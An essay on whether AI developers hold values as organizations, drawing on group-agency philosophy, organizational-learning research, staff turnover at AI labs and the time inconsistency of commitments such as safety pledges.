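Velasquez's argument about bodies concerns who is responsible, and it is compatible with a company's priorities affecting what people do. The employee who types the release command may do so only because a checklist is complete. Critics sometimes describe companies as puppets of outside forces, and Hess replies that a corporation can act from motives of its own. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) also compare companies with human beings. A person's decisions depend on events in her brain that she does not choose, but we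 still count them as hers if her commitments reliably shape those events. Björnsson and Hess see no reason to treat a company differently when its commitments reliably shape what its employees do.

### Did the committee only choose a voting rule?

List and Pettit's committee was supposed to be better evidence of a group mind than a checklist is, because it reached a verdict that most of its members rejected. A reductionist can accept every step of the theorem and still be unconvinced, on the grounds that three people chose a rule for combining their votes and the rule gave a result that two of them disliked.

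Townsend strengthens this reply with an example. A television station asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two shows, *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. A would drop *Mad Men*, B would drop *Game of Thrones*, and C would keep both. Most of them therefore want one of the shows replaced, but most also want to keep *Game of Thrones*, and most want to keep *Mad Men*. These majorities contradict one another just as the committee's did, yet nobody would call the viewers irrational. Each majority is a different pair of viewers, so the totals reflect a disagreement between people, and only a single thinker has to be consistent. Townsend points out that a court's view is likewise just an arithmetic function of its judges' views. Calling the court irrational seems to assume that it is already a thinker in its own right, which is what the dilemma was meant to help prove.

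Pettit answers that a court has to act. It can't both award damages and refuse them, just as a safety committee can't both pause work and continue it. The viewers have no common purpose, and the contradiction is a problem for the station. Townsend accepts that this explains the pressure to be consistent, but the explanation largely supports the reductionist's view. Each judge intends that they uphold the law together, knows that the others intend the same, and can see that contradictory judgments would defeat the purpose. Townsend calls this commitment "an entirely individual affair", and both the voting rule and the motive for adopting it belong to the members.

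The dilemma doesn't refute Ludwig, because his analysis includes the rules people accept as well as their opinions. Even Björnsson and Hess, who believe in corporate agents, rely little on the dilemma. They agree that it rules out one kind of reduction, but they base their case on the more familiar observation that employees carry out policies they never wanted and directors vote according to the company's priorities instead of their own.

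### Dependence and reduction

List and Pettit agree with reductionists that nothing happens in a group except through its members. According to Townsend, Pettit places his theory between two older ones. In the first, which goes back to Hobbes, a group acts when its members authorize some of their number to speak for it. Pettit regards such group agents as redundant, because we can say everything about them in terms of individuals. In the second, which he traces to Hegel, some force beyond the members brings the group to life, and Pettit finds this intolerably mysterious. In his own theory, group attitudes depend entirely on individuals, but we can't translate statements about those attitudes into statements about individuals. *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) compares this position with nonreductionist views in the philosophy of mind. Someone may think that every belief depends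 on a brain and still doubt that "believing it will rain" names one particular arrangement of neurons, because a different arrangement could be the same belief in someone else.

Each of the safety committee's three members can take any of four positions on the two premises, so there are 4³ = 64 possible combinations of views. With premise-based voting, 16 of these lead to a pause. All three members favor the pause in one of the 16, two favor it in nine, and only one favors it in the other six.

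Sixteen different sets of opinions could therefore produce the same fact, that the committee judges it should pause. Philosophers call this multiple realization, and many take it as a reason to deny that a higher-level fact, such as the committee's judgment, reduces to any of the lower-level facts that could produce it.

A reductionist can answer by listing all sixteen combinations and joining them with "or". The resulting sentence mentions only individuals, and as long as the committee follows its rule, it is true exactly when the committee judges that it should pause. The reductionist can even shorten it to "most members think the model is dangerous, and most think its safeguards are inadequate". Reductionism that relies on listing the combinations therefore works for the committee.

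Reducing a value to facts about people and their relations is much harder for a whole company. A lab's priority on safety might depend on a clause in its charter, a checklist, the habits of two departments and the way managers award promotions. The lab could replace any of these with something else and keep the priority. Nobody could list every arrangement that would work, because nobody has thought of them all. These arrangements all make safety count as a reason in the lab's decisions, but that describes the lab rather than the individual people in it. The reductionist can still say that our inability to finish the list only reflects the limits of what we know, and doesn't show that anything exists besides people and their relations. That seems right, but because nobody can write the full list, it can't help someone who wants to know what the lab will do.

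Explanations that mention structure have a similar advantage. Suppose a lab delays a model because two teams must approve every release and one of them hasn't finished its tests. The approval rule explains why the delay would probably have happened even if someone else had been running the tests. A description of the tester, her unfinished work and the manager who read her email would leave that out. The rule also gives us some idea of what will happen with the next model, when the tester may have left.

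The rule has no effect unless people follow it. Björnsson and Hess accept this, and allow that a company's commitments may consist entirely of its members' dispositions and relations. They also allow that when a commitment shapes what an employee does, this may just be other employees influencing her. Bratman proposes a way to accept Ludwig's analysis and still count the lab as an agent. When philosophers explain a person's action by her beliefs and desires, they usually think they have described what acting consists of, not shown that nobody acted. We could likewise say that the lab does decide, and that its decision consists of what its committee, engineers and shareholders do.

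To say this, Bratman has to deal with Ludwig's argument that organizations have too few attitudes to be agents. List and Pettit agree that an agent needs a rich set of attitudes but think some groups have one, as those groups' responses to discursive dilemmas show. Bratman wonders whether the requirement applies to groups at all, because it may be a feature of human agency, which may be only one kind of agency.

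Much of the remaining disagreement is about which things to call agents. If "relations" among individuals include voting rules, job descriptions and the habit of following precedent, reductionism is very difficult to refute, and it is compatible with most of what group-agency theorists care about. The cruder reductionist view that a lab's values are whatever its people, or its most powerful people, personally want is false of any company whose employees follow rules they wouldn't have chosen.

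### Does holding a value require caring?

One might accept that a lab has standing priorities and still refuse to call them values, because valuing something seems to involve feeling. Sepinwall (2014), in *The Unemotional Corporation*, argues that we should stop thinking of corporations as persons because they have no emotions. She writes in the INSEAD Knowledge article that a corporation can't know an act is wrong, because that requires imagining how it would feel to be on the receiving end, which in turn requires memories of how something similar once felt. Blame is also supposed to make its target feel bad, with a sinking stomach and an internal cringe, and a corporation can't feel these things.

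In a later chapter, Sepinwall argues that even if a corporation is a moral agent, it is not an appropriate target of blame, because only a being with feelings can experience guilt. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation* quotes her conclusion that the corporation "cannot, and so should not, be blamed". This narrower argument leaves open whether a lab can have moral principles and act on them, but it suggests that anyone who hopes to change a lab by shaming it should think about which people would feel the shame.

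Björnsson and Hess grant, at least for the sake of argument, that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt and indignation, and then ask what these emotions do. Someone who feels guilty believes that she is to blame for something bad and keeps her attention on it. She reproaches herself, accepts the burden of making amends and tries to change. Following the philosopher Paul Russell, they identify two functions that moral agency might require. Guilt motivates a person directly, not just through fear of punishment, and it keeps moral considerations in view when other matters compete for attention. If something else in a company performs these functions, they think the company doesn't need the feeling itself to be a moral agent.

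Björnsson and Hess use the example of Acme, Hess's imaginary company, which now makes industrial chemicals and has a profitable new line of steel additives. A competitor publishes plausible evidence that the new line has polluted a river. Acme investigates, and its board votes to accept that the company is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, and begins an expensive process that will lead to a cleanup. Many employees become more careful without quite deciding to. Björnsson and Hess say all this could happen even if no employee believes that Acme did anything wrong.

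Björnsson and Hess argue that Acme need not be acting only to protect its reputation. It may have a standing policy of compensating people it harms, which it applies without anybody working out whether doing so benefits the company. The policy might have started as public relations, but human guilt may also have evolved because it was useful, and we don't call guilt insincere for that reason. Björnsson and Hess also suggest that disruption could play the part of guilt's pain. When a company changes its values, the new values conflict with its old habits and plans, and it is motivated to avoid that disruption.

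The argument is more conditional than the story suggests. It assumes that a company can have the equivalents of beliefs and desires, and Björnsson and Hess acknowledge that some readers will find the conclusion so implausible that they reject the whole approach. Whether real companies behave like Acme is a question of fact, and Björnsson and Hess mention the legal scholar Joel Bakan's argument that many corporations fit the profile of a psychopath. LeBar (2019) emphasizes how much they have set out to show, since the relevant capacities must belong to the collective itself and not to its members.

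Acme relies on its members to tell it which reactions are appropriate when one has done harm, and Björnsson and Hess suggest that it hire people with a good practical understanding of guilt. Presumably those people learned about guilt by feeling it. So part of Sepinwall's argument survives, because even if a company doesn't need feelings, it probably needs people who have them. A reductionist might also point out that the managers who designed the line are reprimanded, while the directors, who voted to make steel additives and may have ranked profit above the environment, pronounce the company guilty.

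This theory is useful for thinking about an AI developer because it lets us partly observe whether the organization cares. *Corporate Sincerity* defends a similar test, in which a company that expresses a value is sincere if that value guides what it says and does. Suppose a lab's model helps someone commit a serious crime. An apology would be weak evidence that the lab cares. We would have better evidence if the lab investigated before a regulator asked, found fault with its own release decision, paid for some of the damage and held back its next model until it had fixed the problem.

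Members' feelings still affect how well this works. Björnsson and Hess agree with Russell's suggestion that a company's guilt will normally go deeper if its members share it, although they don't think members need to share it. A checklist can make an indifferent engineer run every test on it, but an engineer who is frightened of what the model could do may think of a test that isn't listed.

### What each view predicts for a lab

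In practice, reductionists and group-agency theorists look at different evidence. To predict what a lab will do, a reductionist first asks who can hire, fire and outvote whom, and what those people want, while a group-agency theorist reads the lab's procedures and looks at how it has decided similar cases. Reductionists can also consider procedures, and Ludwig's version of reductionism is largely about them.

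Suppose a lab appoints a chief executive who wants faster launches, and nothing else changes. A reductionist expects the next close decision to favor a faster launch, because the staff know the new executive controls their careers. A group-agency theorist expects the lab to keep delaying the kind of model it has delayed before, at least until someone changes the rules.

The predictions also differ when the people are more cautious than the organization. Björnsson and Hess describe how directors who personally care about the environment could vote to abandon their company's environmental commitment, because they reason from the company's priorities, which rank profit higher. The directors might also never see the greener options if subordinates dropped them while preparing the proposals. Directors who are privately worried about a new AI model could approve it in the same way, choosing among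 three launch dates because nobody had put a longer delay on the agenda. An observer who had only interviewed the directors would have predicted a delay, and would have been less surprised by the launch after also studying how proposals reach the board.

Ambiguous rules, such as the thresholds that Anthropic says it read cautiously, are a better test than either of these, because neither the wording nor an obvious order from above settles what to do. If the next unclear result goes to different people who lean toward launching, a reductionist expects them to choose the reading that permits a launch. A group-agency theorist expects the earlier cases to count as precedent, so that anyone who wants the looser reading has to explain why this case is different. To tell which prediction was right, an outsider would need the lab's written reasons for both decisions and some knowledge of what the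 people involved wanted.

Group-agency theorists and those who think an organization's values are only those of its people often make the same predictions. If the leaders want to delay a model and the procedures require it, both expect a delay. If one founder appoints all the staff and can quickly rewrite any rule, the group-agency theorist will also want to know what the founder thinks. The same is true of a young company without settled procedures.

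Group-agency theorists and reductionists also both need to know who can amend the rules and how difficult that would be. B and C opposed the pause and had the votes to change the procedure that produced it. A group-agency theorist can predict a pause only if B and C will leave the procedure alone, while a reductionist can predict that B and C will get their way only if they are able to change it.

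## Do an organization's values survive when its people change?

Even if nobody amends the safety committee's rule, A, B and C will eventually leave. Their replacements will not have agreed to the rule, and some may have joined for the salary. Whether the lab still ranks testing above launch dates will then depend on what the people who adopted that priority pass on to their successors.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a person to a club. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. Parfit thought that once we knew everything that had happened, there would be no further fact about whether it was the same club. He argued that what matters in a person's survival is a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and traits, so a woman of seventy need not share any of them with the girl she was at seven. In *Institutional Identity*,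 Rust (2019) applies an adapted version of Parfit's account to clubs and to institutions such as the Crown.

A lab could remain the same lab in this way and still lose its values. Each generation of staff might pass on nearly everything it had received but rank safety slightly lower than the generation before it did.

### What founders can commit a successor to

Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment explains how people can bind one another without a legal contract. It starts from one person's decision. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) imagines that Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, then absent-mindedly walks the other way. Sophia has made a mistake, even if she chose the café on a whim, because a decision gives the person who made it sufficient reason to act on it, other things being equal. But she made the decision alone, so she can cancel it by changing her mind.

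Two or more people make a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed along with the others, and all of them know that this has happened. Bob asks Lily "Shall we dance?", Lily says yes, and they are committed. Because they created the commitment together, neither can cancel it alone. If Lily walks off halfway through, she breaks a commitment that still stands, and Bob is entitled to complain. If they are both tired, they can stop, because nobody else was a party to the commitment. People can also agree beforehand that one of them may cancel the commitment alone.

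In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) argues that Bob has a right to complain if Lily breaks their joint commitment, because he helped determine what they both ought to do. Lily can't excuse herself by saying that she would rather do something else, since personal inclination is not a sufficient reason for breaking a joint commitment. The commitment need not be a good one. Two arsonists who agree to start a fire owe it to each other to go through with it, although morally they should not.

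People can jointly commit to valuing something "as a body", which means acting and speaking, as far as they can, like a single person who values it. They don't have to value it privately. Gilbert describes Marta and José walking to the bank together. Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway there, and José plans to complain about his knee, but getting to the bank is still their collective goal. In the same way, the founders of a lab could jointly commit to valuing safety even if one of them only wanted to please investors.

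Suppose that five founders do this, and ten years later the board hires a chief executive from a software company. In *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, Gilbert (2011) says that someone can "sign on" to an existing joint commitment if she and the existing parties express their readiness for it. If the directors ask the candidate whether she shares the company's mission and she says yes, she has probably signed on. This is true even if she was thinking about her pay, since Gilbert believes that people can enter a joint commitment under considerable pressure. Once she has signed on, she has the same standing as the founders and cannot cancel the commitment alone. If nobody mentioned the mission and she only agreed to run the company, it is much less clear that she joined the founders' commitment.

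The founders may have gained less than they hoped, because it is unclear who the parties to the commitment are once all the founders have retired. If people stop being parties when they leave the company, the founders' successors can cancel the commitment together without consulting anyone who made it. If the founders remain parties, the company needs their consent to cancel it, even though they no longer work there and some may be dead, and few companies would accept that.

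Companies usually settle in advance who may change their priorities. Gilbert describes a group whose members jointly commit to letting one person, Rex, set its goals. Any goal he sets then commits all of them, including those who voted against him and those who have not heard about it. A lab's board has roughly Rex's role. The staff have in effect agreed to pursue the priorities it properly adopts, so a chief executive who wants to rank speed above safety has to persuade a handful of directors rather than thousands of colleagues.

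She could also break the commitment, since it gives her a reason to act and her colleagues the standing to rebuke her, but doesn't stop her. Gilbert distinguishes having the standing to make a demand from being justified in making it. An engineer might have the standing to tell the chief executive that she is breaking the company's word, but be unwise to do so if it could get him fired and he has no other job lined up.

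### Shared policies and the people who merely comply

Michael Bratman tries to explain how people act together using only the ordinary intentions of individuals, without joint commitments. In the lecture *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, two people share an intention to travel to Boston. Each intends that they both go, and that this happen partly because of the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of a car. They intend their detailed plans to fit together, and they adjust to each other along the way. Each keeps the intention only as long as the other does, perhaps because going alone would be no fun. Both people are largely aware of all this.

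On Bratman's account, one traveler can end the shared intention by losing interest, because the other's intention would then lapse too. The one who loses interest may owe the other something if they exchanged promises, but Bratman doesn't think promises are essential. A shared policy works similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* gives the example of two people who each intend that they habitually walk together. A lab's founders could have a shared policy of finishing safety tests before they set a launch date.

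Bratman does not extend this to everyone in a large organization, because thousands of strangers can't all intend one another's actions and an organization consists of posts whose holders can be replaced. He instead uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea of a social rule, a regular pattern of behavior that people also treat as a standard, criticizing themselves and others for falling short. As Roth (2023) explains in a review of *Shared and Institutional Agency*, Bratman thinks each rule has a kernel of people who share a policy of following it, and a penumbra of people who comply for other reasons, such as fear of sanctions or the convenience of doing what everyone else does. Rules of procedure, which govern how the organization makes and applies its other rules, unify the organization.

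The chief executive hired after ten years could be in the kernel, having adopted the policy herself along with the people who work there now. She could also be in the penumbra, in which case she respects the testing rule as long as directors or senior staff in the kernel make it awkward not to.

Roth points out that Bratman's account of shared intention does not allow for a change in the people who share it. An earlier generation can write rules for later ones and cause them to adopt similar rules. But the rational pressure that connects people who share an intention does not extend to successors who never shared it, so the founders have not bound them. Roth suggests that the old rules might seem to have authority only because they resemble the current generation's own, and that successors may be coping with the institution they inherited rather than taking part in it.

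That is a bleak description of someone's job, but it fits much of corporate life, and it also allows rules to last. Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, says simpler theories have a known difficulty accounting for how an institution's intentions survive changes of participants.

Brown's own objection is that Bratman's theory has trouble telling apart organizations that act alike for different reasons. If two companies adopt the same green policy, one for the sake of the environment and the other to attract green customers, Brown argues that we can praise only the first. But a company that cares only about profit may officially record that it acted for the environment. Even careful monitoring of the results might not expose it, because it has a financial reason to make the policy work.

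A change of leadership could change why a lab follows its policies without changing the policies themselves. New leaders might keep a testing rule only because large customers ask about it, and outsiders would see no difference in how strictly the lab applied it until those customers stopped asking. Brown suggests using a company's history to judge its motives, and gives the example of one that has repeatedly accepted lower returns to meet environmental goals. For a lab, though, it also matters whether the current leaders made any such sacrifices themselves.

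### How newcomers pick up a value

Founders can't bind their successors just by making a commitment, so something has to lead each new group to take it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a theory that institutions reproduce themselves largely because members identify with their institution's ends and bring other people in. The philosopher Roy Bhaskar thought that people usually reproduce institutions unintentionally, since they don't marry in order to reproduce the nuclear family. A lab probably depends on both deliberate and unintentional reproduction. A recruiter may look for applicants who worry about dangerous models, while a new engineer may copy the format of a colleague's test report just to finish their own.

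Recruitment does much to preserve an organization's values as its people change. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that an organization's character comes from the people in it, through a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply where they expect to fit in, the organization hires those who seem to fit, and those who don't fit tend to leave. The founder's goals influence who joins first, so they can continue to shape the staff long afterward. In 1998, Schneider and three colleagues tested part of the theory on about 13,000 managers in 142 American organizations and found that managers in the same organization had more similar personalities than chance would explain. This is evidence that organizations sort people, but a personality questionnaire does not measure whether a manager would delay a profitable launch to uphold the organization's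 values.

Schneider's cycle preserves whatever character an organization currently has. A small lab known for caution will attract cautious people. If it becomes famous and its shares become valuable, it will also attract people who would never have applied before. If new leaders change its priorities, the cautious employees will no longer fit, and the attrition that once kept the lab cautious will now remove them. Schneider also warned that a staff of similar people may be slow to notice that the world has changed.

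New employees learn from colleagues what the organization rewards. Dempsey (2015), in *Moral Responsibility, Shared Values, and Corporate Culture*, defines a corporate culture as the intrinsic values that members share and that underpin the organization's goals, and argues that members who share values give one another reasons to act on them. An employee who sees a manager thank someone for reporting a problem will be more convinced that such reports are welcome than if she had only read so in the handbook.

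Written rules can guide people who never met their authors, and a record of past decisions helps newcomers apply the unclear ones. With only a rule that safety comes first, a new member of the release committee can decide that a week's delay is plenty. That decision is harder to defend if the committee once held a model back for two months over a similar test result and recorded why.

### March's simulation of organizational learning

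*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) uses a computer simulation to show that teaching newcomers an organization's ways as quickly as possible can be a mistake.

March's imaginary world has 30 features, each with a value of 1 or −1. An organization has 50 members, and for each feature, a member believes the value is 1 or −1, or has no belief (0). The organization also has a "code", the beliefs stored in its procedures, norms and rules, which starts at 0 on every feature. Over many periods, members learn from the code, and the code is updated from members' beliefs.

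- **Members learn from the code.** When the code has an opinion that a member doesn't share, she adopts it in that period with probability p₁, the rate of socialization.
- **The code learns from well-informed members.** It listens only to members who are right about more features than it is. If the majority of them disagree with it on some feature, it stays unchanged with probability (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where p₂ is its learning rate and k is the number of these members who disagree minus the number who agree.

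If p₂ is 0.5 and the dissenters outnumber the others by three, the code's position has a one in eight chance of staying the same. Neither the members nor the code ever receives information directly from the world.

March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings. The members and the code always ended up agreeing on everything, but not always correctly. Their final beliefs were most accurate when the code learned quickly and the members learned slowly. The code can learn only from people who disagree with it, and quick socialization soon brings them into agreement. If members have a 10 percent chance of adopting the code's belief each period (p₁ = 0.1), a member who disagrees with a settled code has an 81 percent chance of still disagreeing two periods later. If p₁ is 0.9, the chance is 1 percent.

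March also let members leave and replaced them with newcomers. According to Milosevic's notes on the paper, *Exploration and Exploitation* (2015), turnover lowers knowledge when socialization is slow, because the organization underuses what it has already learned. When socialization is fast, moderate turnover helps because newcomers bring different beliefs. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the model, likewise found that low turnover helps and offsets some of the harm of fast socialization.

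March modeled beliefs, not values, which limits how far the result applies to a lab's priorities. In the simulation, reality determines which beliefs are correct, and the code moves only toward the beliefs of people who are closer to the truth than it is. A lab's ranking of safety over revenue has no comparable protection. If newcomers prefer revenue, the lab may move toward their view because they are numerous or senior, whether or not they are right. Someone relying on a lab's promise would also fear some of the change that March counted as learning.

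The simulation applies more directly to the factual beliefs that a value depends on. A lab that cares about safety still has to know whether its safeguards work, and it may learn this from a recruit who doesn't yet share its confidence in them. So the lab would want newcomers to adopt its priorities quickly but its opinions slowly. That is hard because people tend to learn both from the same colleagues, often in the same conversation.

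### The arithmetic of growth

If a fifth of a lab's staff leave every year, about a third of the original staff (0.8⁵) remain after five years and about a ninth after ten.

Growth has a faster effect. A company that doubles every year for three years is eight times its original size, so its original employees make up at most one eighth of the staff. If a is the yearly attrition rate and the company multiplies its staff by g each year, the original employees' share after t years is ((1 − a)/g)ᵗ. With 20 percent attrition and yearly doubling, this is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, after three years. A lab that began with 100 people would then have 800, of whom about 51 had been there from the start and 480 had arrived within the past year.

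These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to leave. If recent hires leave more often than veterans, more of the original staff will remain. The figures also don't account for rank, and 51 early employees who run most of the departments can teach the others a lot.

Suppose everyone at a lab initially holds some value and nobody who holds it gives it up. Newcomers learn it from colleagues, but are only 90 percent as likely to hold it as the people already there. In a lab of constant size with 20 percent annual attrition, the share of staff who hold the value is multiplied each year by 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.9), or 0.98. In a lab with the same attrition that doubles in size every year, it is multiplied by 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.9), or 0.94. After three years, 94 percent of the first lab's staff still hold the value, compared with 83 percent of the second's.

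The 90 percent figure is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it. Both labs teach newcomers equally well, and the growing one loses the value three times as fast because it has three times as many newcomers. To avoid this, it would have to hire people who already hold the value, or rely on rules that work even when many of the people following them don't hold it.

### What happened when founders' models changed

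Some young companies have kept their founders' ideas through this kind of growth. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies studied technology firms around San Francisco from the 1990s on. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) used records of 100 such firms in their first decade to examine how founders' models of employment shaped the way the companies later managed people. Such a model, which the researchers also call a blueprint, covers what should attach employees to the company, whom to hire and how to control the work. One founder might hire for cultural fit and count on loyalty, while another relies on formal procedures or close supervision.

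In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) studied a sample of high-technology start-ups and found that changing a company's blueprint raised employee turnover, which then hurt the company's performance. The departures were concentrated among the most senior employees, which suggested to Baron and colleagues that the main cause was disenchantment among the old guard.

*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) compared how changing the founder's blueprint and replacing a founding chief executive with an outsider affected companies' survival, their valuations and whether they went public. According to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), changing the blueprint was more disruptive. A new leader temporarily slowed the growth of a company's stock price but did not by itself significantly raise the risk of failure.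 *When (Organizational) Change Hurts*, by Hsu, Baron and colleagues, reports that companies that altered the founder's blueprint at some point were three times more likely to fail than companies that kept it.

Some of this difference may reflect companies that changed their blueprints because they were already in trouble. Still, the comparison with new chief executives suggests that a company can keep its way of working after its founder leaves.

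However, a blueprint concerns how a company treats its employees, not its moral priorities, and employees notice at once when it changes. A lab could weaken its safety testing while hiring, paying and promoting people as before. The failure rate also doesn't measure whether a value survived, since a lab that dropped its caution might do very well. The finding about senior employees probably carries over best. People who joined a company because of how it worked have a reason to leave when that changes, and they are often the ones who could have explained the old way to newcomers.

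### Who has left the labs

Founders and leading safety staff have left several AI developers, as these departures between 2018 and February 2026 illustrate.

| Date | Person | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Elon Musk | Founder and board member, OpenAI |
| December 2020 | Dario Amodei | Vice president of research, OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Founder and chief scientist, OpenAI |
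| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Joint head of OpenAI's team on controlling AI smarter than people |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | Founder, OpenAI |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on readiness for AGI, OpenAI |
| February 2025 | John Schulman | Alignment researcher, Anthropic |
| February 2025 | Christian Szegedy | Founder, xAI |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | Founder, xAI |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic |
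| February 2026 | Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba | Founders, xAI |

OpenAI named eleven founders in 2015. After Schulman left in August 2024, three of them still worked there: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba. Musk started xAI with eleven others in 2023, and at least half of the twelve had left by February 2026. All seven of Anthropic's founders, most of whom had come from OpenAI, were still at the company at the start of 2026.

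Several of these people went to another lab in the table. Amodei and some colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, and Leike and Schulman later joined it. So when people who hold a value leave a lab, they may continue to act on it elsewhere, which is good for the world but doesn't help someone who relied on the first lab's promise.

### Two ways to read a departure

A departure can weaken a value that an organization held firmly until then. For example, someone who has argued for caution in every release meeting leaves the lab. Her successor doesn't know why the committee held back a model three years ago, and the newest engineers never hear her explain it. If her departure weakened the value, the lab's decisions should start to change after she leaves, and the lab might have prevented that change by persuading her to stay or by writing down what she knew.

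A departure can also be a sign that the value had already weakened. In that case, the employee lost the arguments first and then resigned, as the old guard did in some of the Stanford project's start-ups. A bonus that kept her in her job would hide that sign without restoring the value.

Leike's resignation looks more like this. He wrote publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and that safety culture and processes had come second to appealing products. If he was right, the change came before he left, though his leaving may have made it worse. OpenAI disbanded the team that he and Sutskever had led, and any colleague who shared his worries lost an ally. This is the attrition Schneider describes, in which each departure makes the organization a slightly worse fit for the next person who feels the same way.

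Schulman's departure three months later is harder to fit into either reading. He said he was leaving to concentrate on alignment research and return to technical work, not because OpenAI had failed to support that research. He joined Anthropic but left after only about six months. Sharma wrote in his resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen how difficult it is to let values govern actions, and that Anthropic faced constant pressure to set aside what matters most. The letter does not establish that the company had given in to that pressure.

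Departing employees' statements or silence can mislead outsiders. Someone who joins a competitor has a reason to criticize the old employer, while someone who still holds shares in it has a reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. What the lab does after the departure is better evidence. If it gives a successor the same power to object and decides the next similar case the same way, the value probably didn't depend on the person who left.

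Staff retention can also be misleading, because people stay at a lab for different reasons. Some believe in it, some are waiting for their shares to vest, and some think they can do more good inside. Anthropic's unusual success in keeping its seven founders has probably helped to preserve its priorities. The company has rules for the time after they leave, but because it has kept them, its decisions so far don't show whether it would make the same choices without any of them.

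## Why do commitments give way when incentives shift?

All seven of Anthropic's founders were still at the company at the start of 2026. That February, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. New leadership can't explain the change, so the case shows that a promise can give way while the people who made it are still in charge.

### Plans that are best only in advance

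The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained one way a commitment can give way in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In their example, it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, so the government announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere, and the government would never have to refuse anyone help. But people can see that the government will want to protect any houses on the plain once they exist, so they build there anyway and the government ends up paying for the dams.

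Time inconsistency occurs when the best plan includes a later step that will no longer be best for the planner when the time comes to take it. This can happen to a government that is neither weak nor dishonest, even if its goals stay the same and it learns nothing new.

Kydland and Prescott's two-period model shows where the trouble comes from. Let π₂ be the planner's action in the second period. Other people choose x₁ in the first period, after guessing what π₂ will be, and x₂ in the second. S measures how good the result is by the planner's own standards. When the second period arrives, x₁ is in the past and the planner can't affect it, so the best π₂ satisfies

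∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

A planner who settles the whole plan beforehand has to count another effect, because what people expect of π₂ influences x₁:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The added term is the benefit the planner gets from others believing the plan. Unless this term is zero, the planner will later want to depart from the plan.

Suppose a lab promises to stop training if its models become dangerous faster than its safeguards improve. Because of the promise, cautious researchers take jobs there, legislators decide that a law can wait, and rivals publish promises of their own. By the time the lab has to stop, it has already received these benefits, and only the losses from stopping remain. Its incentive to keep the promise can therefore weaken even if it wants safety as much as it did before.

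Kydland and Prescott favored fixed rules over choosing the best action each time. They suggested that Congress could pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years, so that nobody could rewrite them to suit the current emergency.

### The mast and the crew

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who sees the fire knows the army will have to fight. A promise is weaker because whoever makes it can still break it.

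In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so that they row on when he begs them to let him go. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) compares constitutions to these ropes, as a way for a society to protect itself from its own later impulses.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster withdrew much of his earlier comparison between a society adopting a constitution and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. The people who write a constitution are often trying to bind somebody else, such as their opponents or the next generation. A society also has nobody outside it to enforce the constraints, as Ulysses's crew did for him.

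Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as an "internal forcing function" that made the importance of safeguards clear to a large and growing organization. The leaders used the policy to bind their staff, but could still amend it themselves.

Thomas Hobbes made the general point in 1651 when he wrote that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". Adding more people to a commitment makes it more binding only if they disagree about whether to drop it. Neither of Gilbert's two dancers can walk away alone, but they can stop together when both are tired. Likewise, a promise that its parties can agree to waive doesn't bind them once they all want to waive it.

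Whose consent a lab needs to change a commitment therefore matters. Anthropic's board must consult the company's trustees before it changes the RSP, but the trustees have no veto. Neither a researcher who joined because of the pause pledge nor a legislator who relied on it has a say in dropping it. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. A corporate charter, by contrast, can require the consent to a change of someone less likely to want it.

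### When a commitment holds

A simple rule helps to show how incentives act on a promise that its makers can withdraw. It is only an illustration, since nobody can measure these things on one scale. Suppose an organization keeps a commitment as long as

V + C ≥ B

where V is the worth its decision makers see in keeping the commitment, C is the cost of being seen to break it, and B is the gain from breaking it.

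Consider a developer that has promised to pause if its safeguards fall behind.

| Situation | V | C | B | V + C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has a clear lead | 6 | 3 | 4 | 9 | Kept |
| Rivals catch up, but a pause seems as useful as before | 6 | 3 | 8 | 9 | Kept |
| Rivals catch up, and a pause seems less useful | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | Broken |

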